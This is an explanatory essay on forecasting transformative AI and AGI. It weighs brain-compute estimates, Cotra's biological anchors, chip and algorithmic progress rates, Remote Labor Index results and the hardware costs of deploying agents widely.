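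*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) forecasts when a developer could first afford to train "transformative" AI, AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures something narrower, the share of real freelance projects that an agent completes at least as well as the professional who was paid for them.

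People also disagree about whether existing systems count as AGI. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, called Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI or "jagged AGI", according to TheZvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. "Jagged" means much better at some tasks than others. By the definition that includes physical work at $25 an hour, Fable 5.2 is clearly not AGI.

### Computers as powerful as a brain

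The oldest hardware forecasts estimate the brain's computing power and predict when a computer will match it. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec based his estimate on the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot-vision programs needed about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes about 10⁹ instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes about 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

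Moravec expected a $1,000 computer to reach that speed in the 2020s, but the date depends heavily on the growth rate. His *Rise of the Robots* mentions a new $1,600 laptop, Apple's 1999 iBook, that performed 500 million instructions per second, or about 310 million per $1,000. Reaching 10¹⁴ instructions per second from there takes 18.3 doublings. Moravec reported that computing power had doubled every 24 months after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. Counting from 1999, these rates give 2036, 2026 and 2017 respectively.

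Moravec's forecast for arithmetic has held up well. At Epoch AI's assumed price of $40,000, each $1,000 spent on an Nvidia B300 buys about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ 4-bit operations per second, or 0.6 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations. Memory is much further behind. He thought a brain-like computer would need 100 terabytes, which would cost about $1.6 million at 2026 prices for ordinary DRAM, though today's agents run on far less.

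Companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, mostly for AI. Moravec did not expect this. He thought AI research would have to wait for cheap machines, because the owners of a $20 million supercomputer had more valuable uses for it than imitating one person.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil used a similar method in his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. He put the brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second and expected $1,000 to buy that much around 2023. Per $1,000, the B300 still falls short by a factor of about 60 in 4-bit arithmetic and 360 in 16-bit. Kurzweil had assumed that the growth rate would keep rising.

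Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy compared four ways of estimating the brain's computing power: from its neurons and synapses, computer programs that do the same job as a part of the brain, its energy use, and the amount of communication inside it. The energy method gives an upper limit. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so by Landauer's principle it can erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits per second at body temperature. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was enough to match the brain, and put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ FLOP/s below 10%.

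The lower figure is about the speed of one H100, and the higher one is a million times greater. A millionfold improvement would take 20 doublings, or 34 years at the recent pace of AI chips and 50 years at the pace Cotra assumed. Uncertainty about the brain's computing speed therefore shifts the date more than any plausible slowdown in chips.

### Cotra's forecast with faster and slower chips

Cotra estimated how much computing it would take to train a transformative model, using six comparisons that she called biological anchors. One is the computing a human brain does while growing up, and another is the total done by all animal brains during evolution. The estimates run from 10²⁴ to 10⁵⁰ operations. She then asked when a developer could afford that much:

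effective computing = spending × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Cotra's median date was 2052, with a range from 2036 to 2100. She assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ operations in 2025 and that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would start at $1 billion in 2025 and double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output. Algorithmic efficiency would improve by about 30% a year, reducing the computing needed for the same result.

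With these inputs, effective computing grows about a billionfold between 2025 and 2052. The table shows when it would reach the same level at other rates. This simplifies Cotra's full model, which uses a probability distribution for the computing required.

| Price of computing halves every | Algorithms improve 1.3× a year | Algorithms improve 3× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 years (recent pace) | 2047 | 2036 |
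| 2.5 years (Cotra) | 2052 | 2037 |
| 5 years | 2061 | 2038 |
| 10 years | 2068 | 2039 |
| Never | 2078 | 2039 |

TSMC's transistor density now takes about ten years to double. If chip prices fell only that fast, Cotra's date would be 16 years later with slow algorithmic progress, but only two years later with fast progress. Fast algorithmic progress brings the target within reach while spending is still doubling every two years, so a difference in chip progress has little time to build up.

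### Where Cotra's forecast went wrong

The threefold rate in the last column comes from Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of Cotra's forecast. It finds that she was close on spending and chip prices but greatly underestimated algorithmic progress. Effective computing grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. In 2023 Tom Davidson updated her model and moved the median to 2043. In 2025 John Crox put newer data into Davidson's version, which moved the date to 2030.

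Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computing needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. She lowered this rate to about 30% a year because she thought progress would be slower on a broader problem than on a simple benchmark. She also wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

The threefold rate is disputed. If the underlying rate is closer to 30% a year, the first column of the table is the better guide, and the pace of chip progress matters a lot.

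The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's whole model amounted to assuming that Moore's Law would continue. Astral Codex Ten replies that AI seems on track to reach AGI before Moore's Law breaks down. Moore's Law has already broken down for transistor density and cost. But Cotra's model only needs computing to keep getting cheaper, and its price has fallen slightly faster than she assumed because designers found other ways to improve chips.

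### The case for less than 1%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders make the most detailed case that slow chip progress will delay AGI. Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, researched possible successors to the transistor for his doctorate. They list ten things that must all happen for AGI to arrive by 2043, estimate the probability of each given the earlier ones, and multiply these to get 0.4%. For the two that directly concern chips, they give a 16% chance that running a human-equivalent AI will cost less than $25 an hour, and a 46% chance that the world will then make enough chips and power. The others include better algorithms, cheap robots, and avoiding war and restrictive regulation.

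The 16% comes from comparing the computing power an AGI needs with what $25 an hour can buy. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the brain at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, near the top of Carlsmith's range. They start from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, multiply by about 1,000 because a real neuron is much more complex than an artificial one, and multiply by 100 because a neuron computes even when it doesn't fire. In 2023 an H100 delivered about 10¹⁵ useful FLOP/s for $2.50 an hour, so a computer that matched the brain would have cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour. To reach $25 an hour, the cost had to fall by four to five orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and they aimed for five to leave money for training and robots.

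They expected chips to supply one or two of those five. Nvidia's performance per dollar had been rising 27% a year, which would give a 38-fold gain in 15 years and leave the last five years before 2043 for building factories. Because an AGI might need less computing than a brain or more, they spread their probability evenly over ten bands, each covering about one order of magnitude, from less than a hundred-thousandth of the brain's computing to thousands of times as much.

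So far chips have improved slightly faster than the assumed 27% a year. By Epoch AI's figures, performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold from early 2023 to late 2025, compared with 1.9-fold at the assumed rate. But even a large error in this assumption would hardly change the conclusion. If chips turned out ten times better than assumed at every level of probability, the 16% would rise to about 26% and the final result from 0.4% to 0.6%. If both hardware steps were certain to succeed, the final result would still be only 5.4%.

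The cost of today's agents is stronger evidence against the hardware estimate. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The average step in the coding-agent records from Zhu and colleagues had 6,550 new input tokens and 523 output tokens, which would cost about 7 cents. If the model writes 60 tokens a second and tools take 60% of the time, an agent would complete about 165 steps an hour, costing about $12. Rereading the cached record probably brings the total close to $25.

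At current chip prices, $25 an hour buys roughly 2.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Unless Anthropic sells at a loss, an agent at that price uses less than a four-thousandth of the computing that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders attribute to the brain. They gave a 20% chance that an AGI would need less than a thousandth. If an AGI does need that little, their table implies a 73% chance of reaching $25 an hour, instead of 16%.

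Today's agents fall short of doing nearly all human work, so AGI may still need much more computing than they do. But Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also expected the answer to depend on software. They were at least 99% sure that if human-cost AGI arrived by 2043, it would be because it needed far less computing than a brain. Their remaining doubts are mostly about robots, factories and politics, which AI benchmarks can't resolve.

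### How far chips could still improve

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that better chips could increase effective computing by about two orders of magnitude within the present paradigm. It takes this figure from the roughly 200-fold limit on CMOS efficiency that Ho and colleagues calculated. Frank's tenfold limit would allow only one order of magnitude.

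Forethought estimates that chips could become about six orders of magnitude more energy-efficient if they approach Landauer's limit. It assumes that an 8-bit operation erases about ten bits at the theoretical minimum energy, which allows 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, compared with about 10¹³ today. Reliable switching needs around 100 times that minimum, which reduces the gain to about four orders of magnitude. Forethought's estimate for software is larger, about 12 orders of magnitude, but it depends on rough comparisons between AI training and human learning. Forethought calls the piece a rough research note.

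These figures estimate how much further hardware can improve, and AI could change how quickly engineers make those improvements. Forethought describes three feedback loops, in which AI improves its own software, designs better chips, or helps robots build more of them. The energy efficiency of leading AI supercomputers has recently improved by 34% a year, and at that rate a 100-fold gain takes about 16 years. If AI doubled the pace of that work, the same gain would take about eight.

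AI can probably speed up circuit design more than manufacturing, because a new process has to go through factories, where making one batch of chips takes months. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders found that EUV lithography took about 25 years to go from early research to volume production, and that gate-all-around transistors took 34 years from the first prototype. AI might have shortened the research, but engineers would still have had to build and test the machines.

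AI has started to help with hardware design. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 designed three working electronic devices from scratch. Designing a leading processor is much harder, and current models still fail most expert tasks of this kind. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tested models in 11 fields, including chip and hardware design, and the best model scored 12% overall.

### If spending stops rising first

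Better chips will account for a larger share of the growth in computing when spending levels off. Suppose general-purpose agents need 1,000 times as much effective computing as today's largest training runs. The table shows how long developers would take to reach that amount.

| Growth in spending | Chips, performance per dollar | Algorithms | Time to 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent trend | Recent trend | 3× a year | 2.9 years |
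| None | +49% a year | 3× a year | 4.6 years |
| None | +49% a year | 1.3× a year | 10 years |
| None | +10% a year | 1.3× a year | 19 years |

The first row uses the 10.7-fold annual growth from Astral Codex Ten. The lower rows may be more realistic once budgets stop growing, because researchers need computing to test new algorithms. If general-purpose agents arrive before spending growth slows, slower chip improvement will have barely delayed them. If they need much more computing than developers can buy by then, progress will depend increasingly on chips, and each further tenfold increase could take several years.

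### One year of the Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index gives a rough test of whether agents can improve much faster than chips. Its 240 freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, took professionals an average of 28.9 hours and cost $632.60 on average. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects.

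In November 2026 Anthropic reported a success rate of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, more than 16 times the rate 13 months earlier. If the recent trend continued, the performance per dollar of AI chips rose by about half over the same period, so better chips alone can't explain the gain.

More chips explain part of it. The computing used for the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, and agents may also have used more computing on each project. Fable 5, an earlier model, scored 16.1% in July 2026, when it could spend up to $150 per project and its competitors could spend $50, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). The July agents also had a new framework in which a second agent inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for corrections. The 2025 and 2026 results therefore don't compare models at equal cost or with the same tools.

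A high score would not prove that an agent can do all remote work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require talking to the client or working in a team, and the index covers 23 of the 64 categories on Upwork, a large freelance platform. Results also vary between tests. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models, including the two in the title, met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees on real tasks from the organisation.

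### How recent forecasts have done

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. He found that superforecasters, people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and things they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

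| Subject | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
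| Solving a famous open mathematical problem | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's comparison covers a short period, and he chose which forecasts to include, including several of his own. It also mostly concerns tests and revenue, so it doesn't show whether forecasts for AGI are too late. But most of the errors were in the same direction, and they occurred while transistor density was improving more slowly than ever. People who expected the end of Moore's Law to slow AI soon were wrong about these years.

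Forecasters were more accurate about the wider economy. Most expected AI to have little effect on output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that it has had little. Hanania similarly argues in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that people who predicted rapid improvement were right, but that the predicted transformation of the world has not yet appeared.

### The first agent and the millionth

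*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains that cheaper computing lets more developers afford a given level of performance and lets the richest developers reach a higher one. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The biggest spenders therefore tend to reach each new capability first, and others follow as the price falls.

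A developer that wants to be first can make up for slow chip progress by spending more. If performance per dollar had been rising 49% a year and then stopped improving, the developer could get the same growth in computing by increasing its spending by a further 49% a year. A large company with eager investors might manage that for a few years. Running the first successful agent would cost little compared with that spending, even at $1,000 an hour.

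Ordinary users compare the agent's price with the value of each task. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, write that many tasks already aren't worth the price of Fable 5.2. On the Remote Labor Index, at $150 per attempt and a success rate of 16.1%, each accepted project would cost $932, more than the average professional charged. At the same price per attempt and a success rate of 41.3%, it would cost $363, which is below the professionals' average price but above their median of $200. A person also has to check the work, because automated graders overestimated the success rates of two leading models by a factor of about 2.5 to 3.

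Better software lowers these costs too, often faster than chips do. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra outperforms the previous version on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. Chips improving by 49% a year would take almost three years to deliver the same saving. Simple tasks can also go to cheaper models. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, Meta charges $0.10 per million input tokens for a model meant for repetitive agent work. That is an eightieth of Fable 5.2's price.

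But software can't remove the need for hardware. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million AI chips in 2026. If each had the B300's 288 GB of memory and used all of it for agents' caches, at the 6.8 GB typical of a coding agent, together they could hold about 250 million agents. The world has more than three billion workers. A B300 that serves 32 agents uses about 44 watts per agent, so a billion agents would need about 44 gigawatts for the accelerators alone, nearly four-fifths of the capacity of all American data centres.

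Wide use of general-purpose agents therefore depends more on hardware than their first arrival does. One company can outbid others for scarce chips, memory and power, but higher bids don't create enough for everyone in the short run. Smaller caches and models would help, as would chips that do more work per watt. If these improvements come slowly, companies will at first use the best agents mainly for work valuable enough to justify the expense, such as drug research or chip design, and only much later for most office work.
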